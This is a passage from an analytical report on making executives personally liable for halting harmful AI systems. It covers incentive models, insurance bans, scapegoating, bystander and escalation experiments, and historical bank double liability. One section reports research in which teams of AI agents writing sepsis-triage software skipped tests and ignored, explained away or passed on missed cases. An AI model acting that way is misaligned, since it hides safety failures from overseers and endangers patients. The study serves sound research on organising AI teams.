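The power to halt a system does not alone change an executive's threshold for using it. With a 2% chance of punishment, she would still wait until she was 91% sure. The power can be more useful when the person who holds it loses little by using it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general required that the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sit on the board of the controlling non-profit but not on the company's, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that the company must also put public safety and security above shareholders' interests. A director who supports an expensive halt can cite that commitment to angry investors, which should reduce K.

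A duty to halt when a set trigger is reached has a stronger effect, because an executive who ignores the trigger breaks the law even if no harm follows. Suppose the law required her to stop the agent after ten unexplained payments in a day. If she had a one-in-five chance of losing £1m for ignoring that rule, carrying on would cost her £200,000 on average, as much as a needless halt. She would stop even if she thought harm very unlikely. She could also tell her board that she had no choice, so K would probably fall too.

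But a trigger works only for dangers that somebody foresaw and could measure. If the agent made nine enormous payments, she would have no duty to stop it.

Another design shuts the system down by default. If the agent stops every Friday night unless the executive signs to keep it running, putting off the decision stops it. Her signature is also evidence that she considered the matter, which makes punishment more likely if she was reckless. Raising q from 2% to 20% would lower her threshold from 91% to 50%, and the default itself may have a larger effect, because people tend to leave things as they are. California's proposed certificate would not have switched off any model automatically if the officer had failed to sign.

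After 50 uneventful Fridays, she may sign out of habit without reading the report. A weekly signature also doesn't help if an agent goes wrong on Saturday. An automatic stop is unsuitable for systems that people cannot safely do without, such as one that allocates ambulances.

The law could instead protect people who halt a system in good faith, for example by barring employers from dismissing them and shareholders from suing them. If this cut K to £20,000, the threshold would fall from 29% to 4% where punishment was likely, and from 91% to 50% where it was unlikely. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because a court that reinstated a dismissed executive could not make her colleagues trust her judgement or promote her.

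A trigger is best for dangers that engineers can describe in advance, while protection for the executive is more useful when she has to judge something new. Both depend on her having the power to stop the system.

Protection combined with a very large penalty can cause needless halts. In the table, an executive with a 50% chance of losing £20m, and little to lose by stopping, halts once the chance of harm exceeds 0.2%. At 0.5%, the expected harm is £5m but the halt costs £10m, so halting leaves society worse off. Mistakes by courts would make her even more cautious. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) warn in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that people who might be wrongly found careless will take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities, especially if they dislike risk.

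How much caution is excessive depends on the size of the possible harm. If the harm were £100bn instead of £1bn, society's threshold for halting would be about 0.01%, and even this nervous executive would halt too late.

### Punishing the executive or the company

Punishing individuals might seem unnecessary if their company had to pay for all the harm it caused. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, contains a model bill. The bill would make frontier AI companies strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would pay however careful they had been.

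Economists argue that a company may want its employees to be careful but lack the means to make them so. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an employee who might cause an accident costing $500,000. The chance of an accident is 4% if he is careless and 1% if he is careful. Being careful costs him $2,000 in effort and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so he should be careful. But the worst his employer can do is withhold his pay.

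To attract a careful employee, the company must offer $32,323, payable only if there is no accident. After allowing for the 1% risk of an accident and the effort of being careful, that offer is worth $30,000 to him. But if he is careless, he still gets paid 96% of the time, which makes the offer worth $31,030. He is therefore careless, even though the company is liable for every dollar of harm.

Now suppose the state can also fine him $100,000 after an accident. The company has to raise his pay to $33,333 to cover the risk, but being careful is now worth $30,000 to him and being careless only $28,000. Accidents become rarer, so the company's total cost for the employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. (Polinsky and Shavell would deduct the fine from the company's own liability, which brings the cost down to $37,000.) In this example, personal penalties for staff save the company money, even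 if it complains about them.

They also point out that an employee may expect to escape blame within a team, which weakens any discipline the company can impose. Steinbuch (2012), in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior*, likewise argued that holding only the company liable is inefficient when somebody recklessly releases an excessively risky product.

The company Polinsky and Shavell describe pays for all the harm it causes, so it wants its staff to prevent that harm. A frontier developer might be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares a possible AI catastrophe with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and concludes that no AI company could cover damage on that scale. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan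 and Anderljung, 2024) explains that the threat of damages gives a company no financial reason to avoid harm beyond what the company is worth. Such a company also risks losing ground to competitors if it pauses. It may therefore prefer to keep a dangerous model running and make life difficult for any executive who disagrees.

This strengthens the case for personal liability in one respect, since the executive's penalty has to outweigh only her own cost of halting. But it also raises that cost, because the company decides her bonus and whether she keeps her job. A company that would have to pay for a disaster has less reason to punish an executive who prevents one. In the model, personal liability therefore increases qS, while company liability should reduce K.

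Friedman proposes making other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible developer cannot, so that each has a reason to watch its rivals. That could reduce K further if competitors came to welcome a halt. But a developer might also take more risks if it expected others to share the cost. To limit this risk-taking, he would make the responsible company exhaust its own funds first, with possible exceptions.

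Arlen and Kraakman explain why punishing individuals is not enough. Individuals often cannot pay for the damage, finding and punishing them is expensive for the state, and some do not respond rationally to threats. A company can often find the culprit more cheaply than the state can. An AI developer, for instance, has the logs that show who saw a warning and when. A company can also make misconduct harder to commit.

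Strict liability can discourage a company from investigating possible wrongdoing by its staff, because the investigation may produce the evidence that gets the company fined. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour high penalties that are reduced if the company monitors its staff, investigates and reports what it finds. Even a company that does all of this would keep some liability. Arlen and Kornhauser would also reward companies for reporting themselves and handing over evidence against the individuals responsible.

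Britain has recently made it easier to convict a company when one of its senior managers commits a crime. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company can be criminally liable for offences that its senior managers commit within their actual or apparent authority, according to the New Law Journal. Previously, this rule covered only economic crimes. The manager must still have committed a crime, and letting a dangerous AI system run is not generally one.

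### What an executive can pay, and who pays for her

A person cannot pay a fine larger than his wealth. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that when an accident would cost $1m, a company's threats alone will make an employee in their model careful enough only if he has at least $939,000 in assets that it can seize. They thought that even chief executives, except perhaps at very large companies, were unlikely to be worth several million dollars. The founders of AI companies can be far richer, but much of their wealth may be shares in the business they would have to halt. A founder with £500m in shares could pay a £20m fine, but he would lose £10m if a halt reduced the share price by 2%.

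Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) concluded that prison may be the second-best option where people have too few assets for fines to work. Prison is expensive, but Polinsky and Shavell note that the state need not imprison anyone if the threat makes everyone meet the required standard. Arlen and Kraakman are more doubtful, because the state has to keep its longest sentences for the worst crimes, and a long sentence for a minor offence may seem unjust even if few offenders get caught. A ban from the industry is a useful intermediate penalty because it takes away future earnings that a fine cannot reach.

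Insurance or an indemnity (a promise by the company to cover the executive's losses) can undo much of this. If a policy paid 80% of an executive's £1m penalty, S would fall to £200,000. With a 50% chance of punishment, her threshold would rise from 29% to 67%, the same as if she had shared the blame with four other people.

In Britain, the FCA's *GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties* forbids firms from paying an FCA fine for a present or former employee, director or partner. It also forbids them from arranging, entering into or claiming on insurance that would cover an FCA fine. The PRA's *Insurance Against Financial Penalties* rules contain a similar ban. Firms may still insure the cost of defending a case, which protects innocent managers from ruinous legal bills but also helps guilty ones contest a case for longer. The FCA's rule does not cover penalties from any other body,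 so a new AI regulator would need its own ban.

A company can also compensate an executive in advance by paying her a higher salary for taking a risky post. This weakens her incentives much less than an indemnity does, because she keeps the extra salary whether or not she is punished. If a regulator fines her £1m, she still loses the full £1m, whereas an indemnity would reimburse her.

Fairfax (2011), in *On the Sufficiency of Corporate Regulation*, argued that US corporate law had essentially stopped using directors' and officers' personal liability to influence how companies behave. Insurers may now be unintentionally restoring some of that liability. According to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, several have added "absolute" exclusions to their directors' and officers' policies, which purport to rule out any claim arising from the use, development or deployment of AI.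 National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes one from the insurer Berkley as the first of its kind.

A company can get round an exclusion by indemnifying the executive directly or by setting up a captive, an insurance company it owns. Fenwick notes that businesses are increasingly considering captives to fill gaps in their AI cover.

Some economists would not ban such arrangements. Polinsky and Shavell would allow employees to buy insurance as long as the employees' liability and the company's together equal the harm, because a company that must pay the rest will not want insurance to make its executives careless. That reasoning fails when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, so the case for a ban is stronger for frontier developers than for most businesses. Insurance also cannot cover some of the punishment, such as a prison sentence or a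 lost reputation.

### Paperwork and concealment

An executive who can escape punishment by showing that she took reasonable steps might spend her time collecting evidence of them. Suppose the executive in charge of the payments agent thinks the chance of harm is 40%. With a 50% chance of punishment, carrying on would cost her £200,000 on average and halting £120,000, so she should halt. But she could commission an outside review, hold two meetings and write a careful memo. If this took £20,000 worth of her time and cut the chance of punishment to 10%, carrying on would cost her only £60,000 in total, so she would leave the agent running.

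Abolishing the defence would not necessarily help. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a penalty imposed on the employee after every accident would have to exceed about $67,000 to induce him to take care. If careful employees paid nothing, any penalty above $50,000 would be enough, because he could avoid it entirely by taking care. They therefore recommend strict liability for the company and a test of reasonable care for the individual. The British duty of responsibility applies roughly this test to individuals.

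But the test works only if a court can tell whether someone was careful, and an executive can show it a file of memos more easily than she can show that she judged well. A regulator could reduce this problem by defining reasonable steps for a halt more precisely. After a serious warning, for example, the executive might have to stop the system within a fixed time or record why she had not and what evidence she relied on. She could still write a misleading record, but she could no longer offer general policies in place of a decision.

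Personal liability can also delay a halt if stopping the system reveals what it has already done. Suppose switching off the payments agent would start an investigation, with a 10% chance that the executive would lose £1m over past payments that went astray. That adds £100,000 to the expected cost of halting and raises her threshold for doing so from 29% to 43%. Doubling the penalty to £2m makes both halting and continuing more expensive, and lowers the threshold only to 33%. Her threshold stays above 20% however large the penalty, because a larger penalty increases her fear of exposure as well as her fear of a disaster.

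*The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus* (Hasnas, 2019) goes further, arguing that making more executives criminally liable for their subordinates' offences would probably increase corporate crime. The calculation shows that tougher penalties can lose much of their effect when a halt amounts to a confession, but it does not establish Hasnas's claim.

The best remedy is to punish the delay more heavily than the original fault. Braithwaite describes the legal scholar Brent Fisse's doctrine of reactive fault, under which an organisation is at fault if it fails to respond responsibly after discovering an offence. Applied to an executive, this would mean little or no penalty for misdirected payments that she stopped and reported promptly, but a heavy one for payments that went out after she knew of the problem. California's 2024 bill briefly contained something similar in its clause for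 honest mistakes.

### The executive as scapegoat

The model assumes that the executive has a choice. If she has no authority to stop the system, a larger penalty punishes her more without bringing a halt forward. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in that position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

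One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. A clogged pipe had also caused trouble for weeks, and the managers who had chosen not to shut down the reactor were less visible than the operators on shift.

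Elish's operators were junior, but companies can also appoint senior scapegoats. In a 1984 book on the drug industry, Braithwaite reported that two American executives he interviewed had the job title "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Lexchin explains that they would serve the sentence if a court convicted the company. Such a person protects the company's other executives and presumably costs the company little more than a good salary.

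With AI, some versions of that post arise less deliberately. Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability* observes that a growing number of compliance and risk leaders are becoming the "named AI accountability owner" without applying for the job. They may have little power over the departments that use the systems. After a failure, the company often has a large say in who is investigated. The lawyer Laurent Cohen-Tanugi, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Laurent Cohen-Tanugi on Scapegoating in Corporate Crime Cases*, complains that employers often have one of their regular law firms represent a suspected employee without disclosing the conflict of interest.

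The law can excuse people who were powerless, under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in America and the reasonable-steps test in Britain. This is less help to an executive whose job description lets her stop any system but who knows that the chief executive would dismiss her for doing it. A court may hold her to the power she has on paper. In the model, her K might be £2m instead of £200,000, which puts her threshold at 80% even with a 50% chance of punishment.

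If the law excused the accountable executive, nobody would be liable, but punishing her would not stop the chief executive from threatening her successor with dismissal too. A legislature could instead make anyone who overrules a halt, or punishes the person who ordered it, personally liable for the harm that follows. The chief executive would then have to consider his own liability before threatening to dismiss her.

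## What experiments show about accountability and stopping

The threshold model assumes that an executive weighs what she would lose by halting a system against the penalty for carrying on. Experiments can test how people behave when several of them could act, or when acting means abandoning something they started. The results offer some support for naming one accountable person, but they also suggest that whoever approved a system is poorly suited to decide when to stop it.

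### Several people who could act

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited students at New York University to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room, and the other voices were recordings. One was of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, choke and call for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not tell how anyone else was responding.

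Of the 13 women who thought nobody else could hear him, 85% went for help before his voice cut out, about two minutes after he began speaking. The share fell to 62% among the 26 women who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among the 13 who thought four others were listening. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166.

Darley and Latané suggested that a bystander in a group might feel less of a duty to act, expect less of the blame, or assume that someone had already gone for help. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A law that names one executive should weaken all three effects for her, as long as she and her colleagues know the job is hers.

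The main effect of a larger group was to delay help for the man having the seizure. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as for a lone bystander. But after 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had gone for help, while nobody in the largest groups had. A minute matters to someone who is choking, and it could matter to a company whose AI agent is paying fraudulent invoices. Colleagues in a company also don't decide independently, because they can see that nobody else looks worried.

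The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and asked whether he was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping when the experimenter came in after six minutes. Nobody who had waited three minutes went for help after that. Staying undecided in this way is very close to deferral. Students in the larger groups also said that the other listeners had made no difference to them, so an executive who leaves it to her colleagues to call a halt may sincerely deny doing so.

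One worry about naming an accountable person is that everyone else will leave it to that person to act. Five women in the experiment believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in a hospital's emergency wards, and all five went for help, after 60 seconds on average. That is mildly reassuring, but the group was very small and the premedical student had no formal duty to act.

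In 2011, Fischer and colleagues pooled several decades of bystander studies and found that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, though the effect is weaker in plainly dangerous emergencies. The effect also depends on the kind of help. In *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were more likely to say they would call the police or help the victim if they were the only witness, but the number of witnesses made no clear difference to whether they said they would confront the harasser or ask others for help.

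Naming someone may therefore matter most when the warning is ambiguous, such as a handful of payments to unknown accounts. Even in the seizure experiment, 26 of the 65 students who answered a questionnaire said they hadn't known exactly what was happening.

### Giving up on one's own decision

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Staw ran the classic experiment in 1976, and Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) describe and repeat it in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All then saw how the divisions had performed over five years and split another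 $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the most money to the division that had received the first $10 million when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw proposed that they were trying to justify their first decision.

Dhanda and colleagues repeated this online with 400 Americans and got a milder result. After bad news, participants who had chosen the division themselves gave it an average of $8.41 million of the $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it $6.99 million. After good news, they gave it $11.49 million and $9.02 million respectively. People favoured their own earlier choice, but they gave it less money when it was failing than when it was doing well, which is the opposite of what Staw found. Those responsible for a failing division put most of the new money elsewhere.

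Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that failure to replicate and another attempt with mixed results.

The best evidence that the tendency persists when people have something to lose comes from a card game. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, had 49 people at a German university play 150 rounds of simplified poker against a computer for a bonus of up to €8.20. In each round they could stake 50 points, see another card, and then either stake 100 more or quit. In some rounds the player made the first bet. In others, one of two computer advisers made it, and players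 knew that one adviser bet at random and the other only when the odds were favourable.

The second bet was worth making only if the chance of losing was below two-thirds. Players were more likely to make it after placing the first bet themselves than after either adviser had placed it, even the one that bet optimally. With an 80% chance of losing, quitting was the better choice. The estimates imply that players who had originally liked their hand would still bet again at those odds about 65% of the time after their own first bet and 49% of the time after the optimal adviser's.

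Responsibility also had a benefit. Players tended to give up too early on good hands, but did so less often when they had made the first bet. An executive who launched a useful AI system might also be less likely to abandon it after a false alarm. But for a system that could do enormous harm, persisting too long is a much worse mistake than stopping too early.

In these experiments, "responsible" means having made the earlier choice, and nobody faced a penalty for getting it wrong. The experiments therefore don't show that liability causes escalation, but they are relevant to deciding who should be liable. Under the British regime, the manager who approved an AI tool would usually also have to withdraw it, which would suggest that her approval had been a mistake. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was in a similar position, because he approved decisions that he might later have wanted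 to reverse.

An obvious remedy is to give the later decision to someone else. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. The monitor in the EU's code of practice is a step in this direction. But a newcomer may understand the system less well than the person who launched it, and each may leave it to the other to stop the system. A company could reduce that risk by letting either of them stop the system but only the one who did not approve the launch restart it.

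An executive's previous mistakes may matter too. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one. An executive whose last halt proved needless may therefore respond to the next warning differently from one who once let a bad product run.

### Answering for the process or for the result

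Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that process accountability (answering for how one made a decision) reduced escalation of commitment, whereas outcome accountability (answering for how the decision turned out) tended to increase it. This is plausible because someone who must answer for results has a reason to keep going until the original choice succeeds, while someone who must explain her reasoning has to deal with the evidence against that choice.

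FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication of this finding, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. They followed the original materials as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They then strengthened the accountability and recruited more people, and again found no effect. If the finding were reliable, it would favour the British reasonable-steps test, which mostly concerns how a manager behaved, over something like section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which takes back an executive's bonus however carefully she acted.

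Stopping a system often means accepting a certain loss now to avoid a possible larger one later. This is hard for people who are loss averse, meaning that losses weigh on them more than equal gains. An earlier experiment suggested that accountability makes people less loss averse, but that result is now in doubt. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) reports two experiments that found no effect of process or outcome accountability on loss aversion.

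Accountability does seem to help with some other kinds of judgement. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that people showed less automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, when researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That is encouraging for a named executive, who will often have to decide whether to believe a dashboard that shows no problem. But both kinds of accountability are closer to judging people on outcomes than on process, so the evidence does not consistently favour judging them on process.

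Process accountability may also help less when judgements are complex. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three studies that process accountability improved judgement more than outcome accountability did in simple tasks, where each piece of evidence counts separately. The advantage disappeared in tasks where the meaning of one piece of evidence depended on the others. Warnings about AI often depend on each other in this way. An agent that posts notes to a shared file may be harmless, and so may one that reaches the internet, but an agent that does both could be coordinating an attack.

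*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that process accountability works by making people search for information in a less biased way, and that this takes time. Process accountability might therefore help an executive who reviews a credit model every quarter more than it helps one who has half an hour to decide whether to shut down an agent.

### Whom the executive answers to

These results may differ because accountability can lead people to think in several ways. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a theory that predicted three responses. People who know their audience's view, and have not yet taken a position, will move towards that view. People who don't know the audience's view will consider the question from more sides. But those who have already committed themselves will put their effort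 into defending what they did.

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of the field similarly concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and how people reach their decisions, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions but does not always improve them.

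An accountable-executive regime meets some of these conditions. It names the person in advance, and the regulator has a legitimate reason to ask questions and is usually reasonably well informed. But an executive deciding whether to halt a system she approved already has an opinion, and she answers to her chief executive as well as the regulator. She may not know what the regulator would think of a halt two years later, but she probably knows that her chief executive wants the system to keep running. The theory predicts that she will drift towards the chief executive's view, or defend her original approval, unless she is also thinking about the regulator.

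This gives a regulator a reason to ask about particular systems before anything goes wrong. If a supervisor asked the head of claims each quarter what would make her suspend the claims model, she would have to think about it before she had anything to defend. Once she had named her conditions, she might also find it harder to explain them away later, because halting the model would be consistent with what she had already said.

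### When stopping creates victims

People generally prefer to leave things as they are. *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) found that having to answer for a decision strengthens this preference if a change would hurt somebody. People can avoid being the person who caused the hurt by delaying the decision or passing it to someone else.

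This suggests the same liability could have opposite effects before and after a launch. Before an insurer launches an AI claims system, the status quo is that claims staff do the work. Launching the system might harm some customers, so an accountable executive hesitates. That fits the caution David Geale described to MPs.

Once the system is running, leaving it on is the status quo. If the executive switches it off, thousands of flood victims may wait weeks for their money, and they will know that she made the decision. Leaving it on may mean that hundreds of claims are wrongly rejected, but nobody has to order those rejections. Accountability could therefore make her slower to switch it off. Staff on neighbouring North Sea platforms faced a similar choice in 1988, when they kept pumping oil after the Piper Alpha platform caught fire.

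The effect should be weaker if halting hurts nobody, as when a developer pauses an internal test. It should also be weaker if the system shuts down by default, because letting it run would then be the change from the status quo.

Firms can make a halt less harmful by keeping enough trained staff to take over, or by building a way to withdraw the system from one group of customers at a time. This would also make it easier for an accountable executive to halt the system.

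### Teams of AI agents with a safety lead

A recent experiment named one member of a group as responsible for safety, but the members were AI agents. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents could behave worse than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

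In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both goals. In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coders. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

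Teams of agents running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs written by its single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data. When they found that it was missing cases, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

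Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the teams. In one, the project manager made a coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and with the power to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The table compares each arrangement with an ordinary team, using averages over the five models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by more testing, finding and fixing |
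|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

Two alternatives that resemble common company policies did not reliably close the gap. One told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. The other told coders to report any concern to the project manager, who would decide what to do. The project manager had no tools for editing files, whereas the safety lead had the responsibility, authority and ability to fix a problem itself. That may partly explain why the lead did better, although the experiment did not test this directly.

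Results on other tasks were less clear. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was 3 to 17 points, and adding only a safety lead helped inconsistently. A lead and a document together brought teams close to the single agent for four of the five models. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well than it had in the sepsis task. In a third task, the agents wrote consulting proposals. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command made teams of one older model score better on ethics than a single agent.

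The experiment is only an analogy for human executives. The safety lead had no salary, career or shares at stake, and no fear of prison. It did the job because it was instructed to, and its developer had trained it to follow instructions. A human appointee might neglect the role, or spend her time preparing a defence. The experiment therefore supports giving one team member a clear safety role and real power, but it does not show whether threatening that person with punishment would help. The lead also improved software still in development, so it never had to stop a service that customers were using.

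### Students, small stakes and no regulator

Many participants in the human experiments were students with little management experience, and professionals may respond differently. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, attended by staff from several advertising agencies, where the effects of accountability differed considerably from those in laboratory studies. Executives have also spent years learning what their superiors reward, which could make them better at spotting trouble or better at protecting themselves.

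The stakes were tiny. A poker player who quit too early lost a few cents, and participants in accountability experiments typically expect only to explain their decisions to a researcher or another stranger. No ethics committee would let researchers threaten participants with ruin or prison.

Real penalties might have different effects from those in the experiments, not just larger ones. A serious threat might overcome indecision that a mild one would not. It might also make an executive more determined to defend her original approval, since admitting a mistake could end her career. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

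Participants also had few ways to avoid the decision. Darley and Latané's students heard the seizure directly and had six minutes to respond. An executive may have weeks to consult lawyers, commission a review or ask a committee. And experimenters gave the bad news to the person who had to decide, whereas the May warning had not reached the leaders of OpenAI's July response.

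## What statistical studies of personal liability show

Participants in these experiments risked a few cents, but a banker in nineteenth-century New England could lose most of what he owned if his bank failed. Economists have compared bankers with more to lose to those with less, and most of their results suggest that personal liability makes people take less risk. The evidence on modern laws is much weaker, partly because a regulator or prosecutor usually has to prove someone was at fault before that person loses anything.

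### Bankers with their own money at stake

Until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they lost their investment and could also have to pay its creditors up to the face value of their shares. Managers typically held a lot of their own bank's shares, so a failure could cost them much of their wealth.

The amount creditors could take from a married banker depended partly on when he married. Traditionally, a wife's property passed largely to her husband, and his creditors could seize it. States then passed laws protecting the property of women who married after the laws took effect. Suppose two bankers each owned $20,000 and married women with $30,000. The one who married before the law could lose $50,000, and the one who married after it could lose only $20,000, although both households would gain equally if the bank did well.

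Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law took effect borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

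These managers were also slower to recognise losses on bad loans in their accounts. That is probably the closest any of these studies comes to measuring deferral. A banker who writes off a loan has to accept that making it was a mistake, much as an executive does when she withdraws an AI system she approved. But unlike withdrawing a harmful AI system, writing off a loan does not stop ongoing harm.

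The comparison is persuasive because bankers did not write the marriage laws, and banks in the same region went through the same depression. Its weakest assumption is that bankers who married after a law passed were otherwise like those who married before it. The later group was probably younger on average, and some may have chosen a wife with the new law in mind. But the effects were largest where liability had fallen furthest, which a difference in age alone would not easily explain.

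This liability is also much more certain than the liability a regulator imposes. The banker owed the money as soon as his bank could not pay, and nobody had to prove that he had been careless. In the threshold model, q was therefore close to 100% once disaster struck. An executive who expects to escape punishment 98 times out of 100 might behave quite differently.

### Double liability in the Depression

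Other economists have compared states, since some gave the shareholders of their own banks ordinary limited liability, known as single liability. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, used data from 1892 to 1930 and concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when the whole financial system was in distress. States with single liability had more bank failures in normal years but fewer in crises, particularly in 1930. The comparison assumes the two groups of states were otherwise alike, which is doubtful. A farming state with hundreds of tiny banks could have had many failures whatever its liability law.

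Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, dealt with much of that problem by comparing banks in neighbouring states. They collected records of about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size during the Great Depression. Six states, including New Jersey and Virginia, had single liability, and six neighbouring states, including New York and Maryland, had double liability. Banks with single liability were 29% more likely to become distressed, meaning that they closed temporarily or permanently, sold themselves to another bank, or raised emergency capital.

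Local conditions could still have differed across a state border. Aldunate and colleagues checked this with national banks, which had double liability everywhere, and the result held. Their decision to count every acquisition as a sign of distress is more debatable. Single-liability banks were 69% more likely to be acquired but only 20% more likely to close permanently, so the headline figure would be smaller if some acquisitions were ordinary business deals.

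In 1928, before the crash, the single-liability banks had no more debt and no less cash than the others. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that these banks may have made riskier loans, or that they may have taken bigger risks after their first losses, which economists call "gambling for resurrection". The owners of a failing bank have a reason to gamble, because they can recover their losses if the gamble succeeds, while creditors bear most of the cost if it fails. If the second explanation is right, liability mattered most after losses had begun, which is also when an executive has to make a halt decision. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

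*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) compared banks in New York, which had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, which did not. All belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so they faced the same capital and reserve requirements. Before the crash, from late 1925 to mid-1929, the New York banks did not hold significantly more cash or capital than the New Jersey banks, and the estimates for them were, if anything, lower. During the Depression, the New Jersey banks lost deposits faster, by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months.

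Anderson and colleagues argue that double liability makes shareholders more careful because they have more to lose, but also reassures depositors, who then watch the bank less closely and are slower to withdraw their money. This resembles the worry that if one executive answers for an AI system, her colleagues will stop looking for trouble. But depositors in the 1920s stood to receive the shareholders' money if the bank failed, which gave them a reason to relax that the executive's colleagues would not have.

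Aldunate and colleagues instead interpret the withdrawals as a sign that the single-liability banks were in worse health. The two studies' findings also conflict less than their conclusions. Both found that banks looked much the same on paper before the crash, but cash and capital are a poor guide to the quality of a bank's loans. Anderson and colleagues also assume that the gap between state and national banks would have been the same in both states under the same liability rules, but New York City's banks may have been too unusual for that assumption to hold.

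Several other historical studies have had mixed results. *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) found that banks borrowed less in states where owners were liable for losses after a failure, while other studies found more borrowing under double liability. Borrowing is an imperfect measure of risk-taking because lenders also respond to the law, and may lend more to a bank whose shareholders are liable for its debts.

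American legislators began abolishing double liability after 1933, even though it seems to have worked. Many of the shareholders who had to pay had taken no part in running the bank and were already short of money, which caused resentment. New federal deposit insurance also made double liability seem unnecessary. Liability that falls on people without control can therefore work on average and still lose political support.

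### Australian bankers and their bonuses

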